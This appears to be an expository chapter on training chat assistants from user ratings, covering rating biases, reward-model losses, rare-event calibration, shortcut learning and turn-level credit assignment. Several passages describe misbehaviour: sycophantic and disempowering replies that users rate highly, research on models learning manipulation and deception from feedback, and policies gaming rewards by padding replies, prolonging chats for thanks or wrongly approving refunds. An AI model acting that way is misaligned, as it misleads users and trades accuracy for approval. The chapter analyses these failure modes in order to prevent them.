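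A user's relief is a fair sign of helpfulness when the assistant produced the good outcome, say by finding a lost booking. In many chats, though, the assistant only reports facts it cannot change. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy after a favourable outcome, so we should expect users to give the assistant some credit for good news and some blame for bad news, even when it only reports the news.

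This can change the approval rate even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose every customer leaves a rating, and 90% press thumbs-up when correctly told yes but only 50% when correctly told no. In a month when 20% of refund questions come too late, approval is $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$. After the holidays, when half of them come too late, approval falls to 70%, although the assistant still answers every question correctly. The shop can avoid attributing such a drop to the assistant by comparing versions only on similar questions.

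Even then, a version that wrongly says yes to late customers would get higher ratings. To find out which wording of the refusal customers prefer, the shop has to compare only correct refusals, so someone has to check the answers against the rules.

### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Experiments don't show how people rate chatbots in ordinary life, where they choose the topic and whether to give a rating. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied these everyday ratings on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divided into three kinds.

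- Reality distortion potential: the model could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the model, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having the model write the messages to a partner.

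The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or did next. To measure how common such conversations are, the team took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. According to Anthropic's summary, severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgment distortion potential in 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion potential in 1 in 6,000. Moderate cases are more common, especially in some topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

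The ratings came from a separate collection of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, the share was higher in conversations where that potential was moderate or severe.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at the smaller number of conversations with signs that the potential had been realised. Where users seemed to have taken an action or adopted a value judgment that was not really theirs, the share of thumbs-up fell well below the baseline. Where they seemed to have adopted a false belief, it stayed above. The rough model would predict this, because users who regret sending a message have learned something about the result and correct their rating, whereas users who still believe something false have no reason to. However, the low ratings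 for actions are partly a result of how the classifier identified these conversations. One of the signs it used was the user's own regret, in phrases like "you made me do stupid things", and people who write that are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

The main finding has several limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. Few users rate conversations at all, and those who do may mostly rate ones that went very well or very badly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for programmers in which users rated 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The Claude.ai ratings also apply to whole conversations rather than single replies. Because the data are observational, they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users looking for confirmation may also rate more generously than users with a broken program. However, the researchers checked whether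 the topic explained the difference and found the same pattern across topics.

Timing could explain some of the higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so these conversations fall disproportionately in months when ratings were higher overall. If timing were the only reason, their approval could be at most 83.7%, the best month's average, which is about 4 points above the baseline. Comparing conversations within each month would show how much of the difference is due to timing.

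Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between replies, would favour such conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew one from a model instructed to give such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The team picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies. As the sets grew, the chosen replies became neither much more nor much less disempowering. For comparison, the team also ran two artificial scorers, one that always picked a disempowering reply and one that always avoided them.

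This preference model, which Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore seems to favour disempowering replies less than thumbs ratings do. But it does not protect against them either, at least on prompts the researchers selected to be difficult. The grader that sorted the replies was noisy, which would hide a small effect in either direction.

A developer can add that protection by other means. In a later analysis of conversations where people sought guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic wrote synthetic training examples based on the situations where Claude was most prone to sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance.

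### When the user is the better judge

There is also a good case for using users' ratings, since users know what they need and an annotator has to guess. A user who asks for a toast that will make their sister laugh can judge whether the draft will work at least as well as any annotator. Hearts at Meta also correlated with whether users came back, which suggests they carry some information about lasting satisfaction.

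Outside judges can also be wrong about what is good for people. In one test conversation from *Who's in Charge?*, a user who is behind on a report and has not eaten by early afternoon asks the model to "just decide for me". The first reply tells the user to stop and eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The second also advises eating first, but adds that the user knows their own body and work best, and ends by asking which option sounds more doable. The grader classed the first reply as disempowering. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores work like those of the InstructGPT reward model, the gap means about 73% of judges would prefer the first reply.

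A tired user who defers to the model when the stakes are low and the advice is the same is probably not making a mistake. They would probably stand by the request the next day, which is a reasonable test of whether deference serves someone. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. By the same test, deference did not serve users who sent an ex-partner a message the model had written and immediately regretted it. Some of the "disempowering" conversations with a thumbs-up were therefore probably just helpful, so the "disempowering" label cannot be used as a stand-in for harm.

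A thumbs-down deserves more trust than a thumbs-up, because a user who presses it has usually noticed something specific, such as code that doesn't run or an answer to a different question. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models corrected many faults only when given the user's complaint. Anthropic suggests that users send less feedback about basic failures as models become more capable. The rise in approval during 2025 is consistent with that, but a change in who rates could also have caused it. A thumbs-down is misleading mainly when a correct answer disappoints the user or the assistant properly refuses a request. A thumbs-up can also mislead, since users sometimes reward a model for going along with a bad request.

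Written feedback raises similar doubts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that it is a good way to learn about users but a noisy signal to train on. In one message from the paper's data, a user praises an answer and asks the model to continue from step 17, which could mean that the answer was good or that it stopped too early.

How far to rely on the user depends on the task, and often on which aspect of the reply is in question.

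| Task | What the user can judge when the chat ends | What needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email | Whether it sounds like them and says what they meant | Any facts the model added |
| Fixing a program | Whether it now runs | Security flaws, later upkeep, time saved |
| Explaining the shop's refund rules | Whether the answer was clear and to the point | Whether the answer was correct |
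| Advice about a quarrel | Whether the model understood their account | The other person's side, and how things turned out |
| Explaining a symptom | Whether they understood the explanation | Whether it was medically sound |

For the email, a developer could reasonably train on little besides ratings. For the quarrel and the symptom, ratings can still show which replies confused or offended people, but the developer should not use them to decide what the model tells people. The refund rules are an easier case than those two because the shop can check every answer.

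The balance also shifts as models improve. Suppose that a rating is the sum of the real result and everything else (tone, agreement, news and the user's errors), and that the two vary independently from one chat to another. With $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviation of the result and $\sigma_o$ for that of everything else, both measured in rating points, the correlation between ratings and results is

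$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_o^2}}.$$

The results of an early assistant that often misreads the question vary widely. If $\sigma_r$ is 2 and $\sigma_o$ is 1, the correlation is 0.89, and the shop can safely pick the replies customers like best. Once the assistant gets nearly everything right, $\sigma_r$ might fall to 0.5, which lowers the correlation to 0.45 even though customers judge replies the same way as before. The correlation can fall below zero if the more flattering replies are also less accurate, so that the two parts no longer vary independently. A shop that used ratings to improve a bad assistant could therefore make the assistant worse if it keeps using them in the same way once the assistant is good.

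## Turning ratings into a reward model

Suppose the shop decides to train on its customers' ratings anyway, if only to learn which explanations they find clear. A few of the conversations in its log have a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. To build a reward model from this log, the shop has to label replies as good or bad, fit a model to the labels, correct the model's scores and test what those scores depend on.

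### Labelling the replies

Replies with a thumbs-up are clearly positive examples and those with a thumbs-down are clearly negative, but most replies have no rating. The shop can count unrated replies as negatives or leave them out, and the choice can change which reply scores highest. The table below adds thumbs-down counts to the thumbs-up counts for the refund question. All the counts are invented and are per 1,000 customers.

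| Reply | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up as a share of all replies | Thumbs-up as a share of rated replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain no | 10 | 40 | 1.0% | 20% |
| Softened no | 40 | 20 | 4.0% | 67% |
| Wrong yes | 25 | 2 | 2.5% | 93% |

The plain no scores lowest whether the shop counts unrated replies as negative or drops them. If it counts them as negative, the softened no scores highest, as before. If it drops them, the wrong yes scores highest, because it pleases nearly everyone who rates it.

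Han and colleagues counted every reply without a heart as a negative. A developer who does this also has to allow time for late reactions. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* describes the same problem in advertising. If the company records an ad as ignored as soon as it appears, the training data fill with "fake negative" examples that users click later.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the WildChat conversations, using each user's next message as feedback on the reply before it. A language model sorted these messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It counted a follow-up question on the same subject as mildly positive and chose the neutral middle level when the evidence was weak. The team then dropped most of the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 labelled replies.

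Some users had complained about refusals that were correct. A second check found and corrected about 572 of these cases, or 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller of the team's two reward models preferred a proper refusal to an improper answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without it. However, accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. A few hundred labels can therefore greatly shift a reward model towards preferring refusals or answers. Han and colleagues tried to filter out similar cases with a small safety classifier, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead.

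A thumbs-down on a correct "no" is an unfair complaint, and the shop can find such ratings by checking delivery dates. It should probably drop them rather than relabel them as positive, since a correct answer can still be rude or confusing.

### Three losses

A loss is a number that training makes as small as possible. Three losses are common for this kind of data, and they need different kinds of feedback.

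| Loss | What the shop has to collect | What training produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Single replies, each with a yes-or-no label | A probability for any reply |
| Bradley–Terry | Two replies to the same message and a choice between them | A score for comparing replies to the same message |
| KTO | Single replies labelled good or bad | A new policy, without a separate reward model |

**Cross-entropy.** Let $s$ be the label on a reply $y$ in conversation $x$, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The model computes a number $u(x,y)$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability $p = \sigma(u(x,y))$. The loss for one example is

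$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big],$$

with natural logarithms. Suppose the softened no gets a thumbs-up from 4% of customers and everyone else counts as a negative. A model that predicts 4% has an average loss of $-(0.04\log 0.04 + 0.96\log 0.96) = 0.168$. Predicting 10% raises the loss to 0.193, and predicting 2% raises it to 0.176. The loss is lowest at the true rate, so the model learns to predict how often customers click.

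Peng and colleagues extended this to ordered labels, an approach that would also suit star ratings. They removed the neutral level, which left four levels, and their model predicts the probability that the feedback is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

**Bradley–Terry.** This is the loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's rankings. Let $y_w$ be the reply that someone chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The loss is

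$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a customer sees the plain no and the softened no side by side and picks the softened one. If the model scored them 0.2 and 1.2, the difference is 1, the predicted chance of this choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

Only the difference between the scores of replies to the same message matters, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. Scores for different messages therefore may not be comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* reports this problem with using low average scores to find difficult prompts. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and romantic role-play was over-represented fourfold among the selected prompts.

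A feedback button produces single labels, but a Bradley–Terry model is trained on pairs. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model trained on these labels with cross-entropy was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

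That test is easier than learning from real feedback. The team kept either the winning or the losing reply at random, so every prompt had an even chance of a positive label, and the model had to use the reply to predict it. In the shop's data, the question itself predicts the rating, because customers with late refund claims are unhappy with most answers.

**KTO.** Kahneman–Tversky optimisation adjusts the policy directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ for the policy during and before training, write

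$$g(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

for how much likelier training has made a reply. The loss for one example is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(g(x,y)-z_0))\big] & \text{if the reply is labelled good,}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-g(x,y)))\big] & \text{if it is labelled bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$, the same measure of overall drift used in the training loop. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad examples, respectively.

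Suppose the softened no is 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and training has made each token about 5% more likely, so $g$ is about 5. Let $z_0 = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights equal 1. The loss is $1-\sigma(0.4) = 0.40$ if the customer pressed thumbs-up and $1-\sigma(-0.4) = 0.60$ if they pressed thumbs-down. Before training, $g$ and $z_0$ were both 0 and the loss was 0.5 for either rating, so making the reply more likely reduced the loss only if the customer pressed thumbs-up. If training had raised $g$ by moving the whole policy far from its starting point, $z_0$ would have risen too and cancelled the gain.

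Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. The refund table has 75 thumbs-up and 62 thumbs-down, a ratio of 1.2, so equal weights fall within this range. In one experiment, the team discarded up to 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. KTO still did better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs, even though DPO had the full data.

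A model trained with KTO on only one reply per prompt, and so without pairs, won 63% of comparisons against the reference answers in the data. A model trained with DPO on pairs won 60%. The margins of error overlap, so this is better evidence that KTO can match DPO without pairs than that KTO beats DPO.

KTO's loss flattens out when $g$ is far from $z_0$, so an example that strongly contradicts what the policy has learned has little effect. This limits the damage from accidental clicks, but it can also keep the policy from learning from examples that are correct but hard to learn. It doesn't protect against a consistent bias. If most late customers press thumbs-down on the plain no, KTO will make that reply rarer.

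In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose KTO for their simulations because chatbot companies mostly get thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on single replies. They repeated the KTO training with new conversations from each updated policy. This repetition matters because KTO learns only from replies that someone has already labelled, whereas a reward model can score any reply the policy writes.

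### Balancing rare reactions and correcting the scores

When only 1 reply in 1,000 gets a heart, a model that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time. Almost all the training data would be negatives, and once positives are scarce, extra negatives have little influence on the estimates. *Rare Events*, a set of statistics notes, takes this point from King and Zeng (2001), who studied events such as wars in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Developers therefore increase the share of positives in the training data. Han and colleagues raised hearts to 1 in 10 of their million training examples.

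This inflates the model's predictions. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, and a rate of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9, so balancing multiplies the odds by $999/9 = 111$. If the developer samples at random within each class, the factor is the same for every reply. A score of 0.5 means even odds in the balanced data, but 1 to 111 in live use, which is a probability of $1/112$, or about 0.9%. For any score $p'$, the live probability is

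$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + 111\,(1-p')},$$

which is a case of a formula that Haupt derives for any sampling ratio. On the log-odds scale the correction is a subtraction:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log 111 = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - 4.71.$$

Another option is to give each remaining negative extra weight in the loss. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that subtracting the constant afterwards gives more precise estimates than weighting does on the same sample.

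The correction matters when the reward is the probability itself. Suppose one style of answering always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both average 0.5 before the correction, but afterwards the steady style averages 0.9% and the variable one 3.8%. Training on uncorrected scores would therefore not favor the variable style, even though it attracts about four times as many hearts. The correction also matters when the developer adds the score to other rewards or uses it to forecast how many reactions a new version will get. It makes no difference when the developer only ranks replies, because it preserves their order, or when the reward is the log-odds, because subtracting 4.71 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

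The developer has to correct each score before averaging. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) gives an example of two equal-sized groups with true risks of 10% and 50%, for which a model predicts 14% and 60%. Multiplying the predicted odds by 2/3 corrects both predictions. Calculating the factor from the average true and predicted risks, 30% and 37%, gives 0.725, which corrects too little.

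Subtracting 4.71 works only if the model is calibrated on the balanced data, meaning that 30% of the replies scored 0.3 in that data get a heart. The developer can check the corrected scores against reactions in a sample of ordinary traffic. If they disagree, a common fix is Platt scaling, which chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit $\sigma(a\cdot\text{score}+b)$ to the outcomes. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) warns that Platt scaling can fail here unless it would also have calibrated a model trained on all the data, and recommends fitting a more flexible curve in other cases.

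### Shortcuts the model can learn

A reward model can predict ratings well without learning much about replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) traces part of the problem to confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the data a model sees and the outcome it predicts. Users rate replies to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn to favour jargon for everyone.

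A reward model can predict ratings partly from a conversation's topic, without judging the replies. Suppose half of the shop's rated chats are about parcel tracking, where 80% of ratings are thumbs-up, and half are about late refunds, where 20% are. Reward models are commonly tested by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A model that only detects the topic would rank 64% of such pairs correctly and tie on another 32%, for an AUROC of $0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80$, yet it would give every answer to a refund question the same score. Meta's heart model reached 0.85, but hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, so we can't tell from that figure alone how much the model learned about the replies.

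A reward model that relies only on the topic gives the policy nothing to learn from, but it does no other harm while the topic is fixed. Shortcuts based on things the policy can change are more dangerous. If thorough answers are both long and popular, the reward model may reward length, and the policy can then pad its replies. The mood of earlier turns is another such shortcut, since a customer who has thanked the assistant throughout will probably press thumbs-up whatever the last reply says. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta's models of user reactions relied too heavily on this cue.

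A reward model can also use one good quality as a proxy for another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a public dataset of replies scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained Bradley–Terry models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They tested each model on data like its training set and on data in which the correlation was negative.

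| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A test on similar data would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so this degree of overlap is realistic.

### Remedies

The simplest fix is to compare ratings only within the same topic or the same customer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that such controls change what the model measures and can remove real differences in quality along with the shortcut. If customers prefer longer refusals because those refusals list other remedies, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for listing them.

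Matched pairs avoid this by changing one thing at a time. The shop could write two refusals that differ only in that one mentions a free repair, and label that one better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses training on pairs like this, where only one attribute that should matter differs. For features that shouldn't matter, the shop can use ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds selected ties to the training data to make models rely less on features such as length. If the Bradley–Terry loss treats a tie as half a win for each reply, it is lowest when the two scores are equal. Labelling two replies as a tie when they differ only in a warm goodbye therefore teaches the model to ignore the goodbye. Someone still has to decide which features should count, and customers might reasonably disagree about the goodbye.

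Changing the reward model's design can also help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, who mostly wrote different kinds of prompts. A model with a separate output for each group was better than a plain one at predicting how each group would rate replies to the other's prompts. Penalising the model during training for keeping information that revealed a rater's group improved its predictions further. But when each group had rated only its own kind of prompt, all three designs scored below 55% on the other kind, close to chance.

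No design can make up for comparisons that nobody collected, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for randomised data collection. The shop could write two correct refusals and choose at random which one each late customer receives. Any systematic difference in thumbs-up ratings would then come from the wording rather than from who was asking. Collecting ratings from many people also helps. Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

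### Testing on new people and questions

If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the data for testing, the test set contains the same users, topics and shortcuts as the training set. A better test holds out whole groups, such as a topic, a country or the most recent month. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out of five foods, where four always came from the same category, such as fruit. The model seems to have learned to pick whatever was not fruit. When the main category changed, it often did no better than guessing.

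Reward models can also go out of date quickly. Meta trained one on annotators' choices up to September 2024. It agreed with 72.5% of the choices in September's batch but only 57.2% in October's, where guessing would have given 50%. Retraining with the October data brought the figure back to 72.1%.

Noisy test labels can hide improvements in a reward model. Training raised one model's accuracy from 59.0% to only 60.2% on pairs of replies judged by a single Meta annotator, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators agreed. Feedback buttons rarely give a developer several opinions on the same reply, so a test built from them may understate an improvement.

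WildReward's results are mixed but encouraging. The larger model scored 69.7% on a test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones written in a more attractive style, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward did better because users complain about long answers that are wrong. On RewardBench, an older and broader test, the larger WildReward model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%.

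WildReward was also better than the Bradley–Terry models at telling well-received replies from badly received ones across different conversations, as expected, since its loss puts scores on a common scale. But the same language model labelled both the training data and this test, so the result partly measures agreement with that labeller. After Platt scaling, WildReward's confidence was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for one conventional model.

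Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train a policy, raising its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. The gain depended on scoring new replies as the policy changed. When the team scored a fixed set of replies in advance, the average reached only 58.6.

None of these benchmarks covers the shop's refund rules, but the shop can write its own test. It could take 200 late claims, write a correct refusal and an incorrect approval for each in the same plain style, and count how often the reward model scores the refusal higher. With the click rates in the invented table, a model that had learned its data perfectly would score the incorrect approval higher every time, and the shop would have to add a separate reward for correct answers.

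## Working out which turns earned the rating

The reward models described so far score one reply at a time, but a rating left at the end of a chat covers everything the assistant wrote. Credit assignment means working out which turns deserve the credit or blame for a result known only at the end.

### One score for twenty turns

Write $x_t$ for the conversation up to the user's message in turn $t$, $y_t$ for the model's reply and $r_t$ for the reward after it. In a conversation of $T$ turns, the return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on,

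$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a final rating $R$, this reduces to $G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R$. With $\gamma = 1$, every turn has the same return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first of 20 turns gets 13.5% as much credit as the last, whether or not the last turns mattered more.

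REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes reply $y_t$ more likely, $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average rating. With $\gamma = 1$, training makes every reply in a conversation more likely if the conversation was rated above average, and less likely if it was rated below. If a conversation with 19 good replies and one bad one gets a thumbs-down, training makes all 20 less likely.

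These mistakes average out over many conversations, because good replies also appear in chats that users like. But the developer needs more chats when the chats are longer. If every turn contributes equally and independently to the rating, each turn explains half of the variation in ratings in a two-turn chat, but only 5% in a 20-turn chat. The other 95% is noise when judging that turn.

Newer algorithms can have the same problem. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples several attempts at a task and scores each against the group's average. The standard version gives every turn of an attempt the same credit, as Li, Rodriguez and Leventis point out in *Hybrid Advantage Shaping with Goal-Aware Attention for Per-Turn Credit Assignment*.

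### Crediting the change in the predicted rating

Suppose the shop has a model that predicts, at the start of a chat and after every turn, the chance of a thumbs-up. The shop can credit each turn with the change in the prediction, and the last turn with the difference between the actual rating and the last prediction. Here is an invented chat with a customer whose refund claim is too late.

| Turn | Assistant's reply | Prediction after the turn | Credit |
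|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.60 | |
| 1 | Finds the order | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2 | Says the refund deadline has passed | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| 3 | Offers a free repair | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 4 | Books the repair | 1 (actual thumbs-up) | +0.45 |

The credits add up to 0.40, which is the rating of 1 minus the model's initial prediction of 0.60. A wrong prediction partway through the conversation doesn't change this total, but it moves credit between neighbouring turns. If the prediction after turn 2 had been 0.60, the refusal would have received −0.15 and the offer of a repair −0.05.

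The refusal gets the lowest credit in the chat even though it was correct. Part of the drop comes from the customer's own message. If the customer mentioned in turn 2 that the parcel arrived 41 days ago, a model that had learned how customers who write in late tend to rate might already have lowered its prediction from 0.75 to 0.45 before the assistant replied. The shop can therefore make another prediction after each user message and credit the reply only with the change that follows. The refusal's credit would then be −0.05. This removes most of the penalty for giving bad news, but wrongly agreeing to the request would still have earned more credit.

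### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can easily change what the policy learns. Suppose the shop adds 0.1 each time a customer says thanks. A policy that prolongs a chat to collect 20 thanks gets 2 points from them, twice the reward for a thumbs-up.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The developer chooses a function $\phi$, called the potential, that gives a number to each state $s_t$ of the conversation. The extra reward for a turn is

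$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t-1}).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, adding these up over the whole conversation cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$. If the developer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every conversation, this equals $-\phi(s_0)$, which was fixed before the model wrote anything. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best. With $\gamma$ below 1, the discounted sum cancels in the same way.

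The credits in the table, for example, use the predicted chance of a thumbs-up as the potential. The extra rewards are +0.15, −0.35, +0.15 and −0.55, and adding the rating of 1 to the last one gives +0.45. The shop could also make its bonus for thanks safe by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of thanks so far. The policy would then get 0.1 for each thanks and lose the total at the end of the conversation.

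The guarantee holds only if each reply is trained on all later rewards as well as its own. From turn 2 onwards, the credits sum to 0.25, which is the rating minus the 0.75 predicted before that turn. A developer who trains each reply on its own credit alone gets a less noisy signal, but any errors in the predictions then become errors in the reward. The guarantee also applies only to the original reward, so if customers prefer an incorrect "yes", shaping helps the policy learn more quickly to give that answer.

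Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, learned a potential from results for whole dialogues. They used the telephone reward of 20 points for success minus 1 per turn. Their network put out a number $\hat r_t$ after every turn, and they trained it to make these numbers add up to the dialogue's return, with the loss

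$$\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t\Big)^2.$$

The network's output at each turn then served as the potential. In simulation, policies learned faster with it than with a hand-designed potential, which also required knowing the user's task. In a test with paid callers, policies trained on 400 dialogues improved faster early on than policies without shaping. The network had learned from a simulated user whose goals were known. A developer using chatbot ratings would have to learn the potential from users' own scores, which is harder.

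### Learning from Alexa users' final scores

In 2017, a Montreal team tried to learn from such scores with MILABOT, its entry for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university competition to build a system that could chat aloud about popular topics. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) explains why the team wanted to train on whole conversations. If a user asks to talk about politics, a joke may please them for one turn, but they may then be disappointed that the system cannot debate. A short news item might please them less at first but lead to factual questions that the system handles better.

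MILABOT had 22 components that each proposed replies, and a policy chose among the proposals. When a conversation ended, the application asked the user for an optional score from 1 to 5. The team trained the policy with REINFORCE on a few thousand scored conversations with an earlier version of the system.

Since the earlier version had chosen those replies, the team had to reweight them by how much more likely the new policy was to choose them. In principle, the weight for a turn is the product of these ratios over all turns so far. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of 20 replies, the product is about a million, and that conversation outweighs the rest. The team therefore used only the current turn's ratio, which added some bias but reduced variance.

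They also spread the final score over the turns, as the longer report, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), describes:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user's next message was negative,}\\ R/T & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This method uses the user's reaction to locate the bad turns, but it is not potential-based, so it changes the objective. A reply that annoys the user earns no reward even if it improves the rest of the conversation. In the shop, a correct refusal would often earn no reward, however happy the customer was with the repair.

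The final scores were hard to predict. The team fitted a reward model to 23 features, including the length of the reply and the mood of the user's last message. On new conversations, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores, and its mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always guessing the average. The report attributes this to the small dataset and the scores themselves. One misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of an otherwise excellent conversation, and scores also depended on speech recognition errors, the user's mood and whether they had expected the system to play games.

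The team trained a rival policy with predicted annotator ratings as the reward, instead of users' scores. Annotators had rated about 200,000 possible replies for appropriateness. The policy trained in a simulated conversation so that it could take later turns into account. The team compared the two policies in three A/B tests with real users.

| Test in 2017 | Trained on users' final scores | Trained on annotators' ratings |
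|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 2.86 | 3.15 |
| 6 to 15 August | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.03 | 3.06 |

Serban and colleagues highlight the score of 3.15, which was significantly higher than every other policy's in that test. But both policies average about 3.0 over the three tests when their scores are weighted by the number of ratings. In the first test, the policy trained on users' scores held the longest conversations but scored 2.86, the same as a simple rule for choosing replies, so longer conversations did not necessarily get higher scores.

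The annotators' ratings were also flawed, because annotators often overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when the system repeats them. Annotators provided far more data about individual turns than users did, but the users' scores measured what the team wanted to improve. MILABOT's results show how little a policy can learn from a few thousand final scores, but they don't show that either source was better.

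### Turn-by-turn satisfaction from session labels

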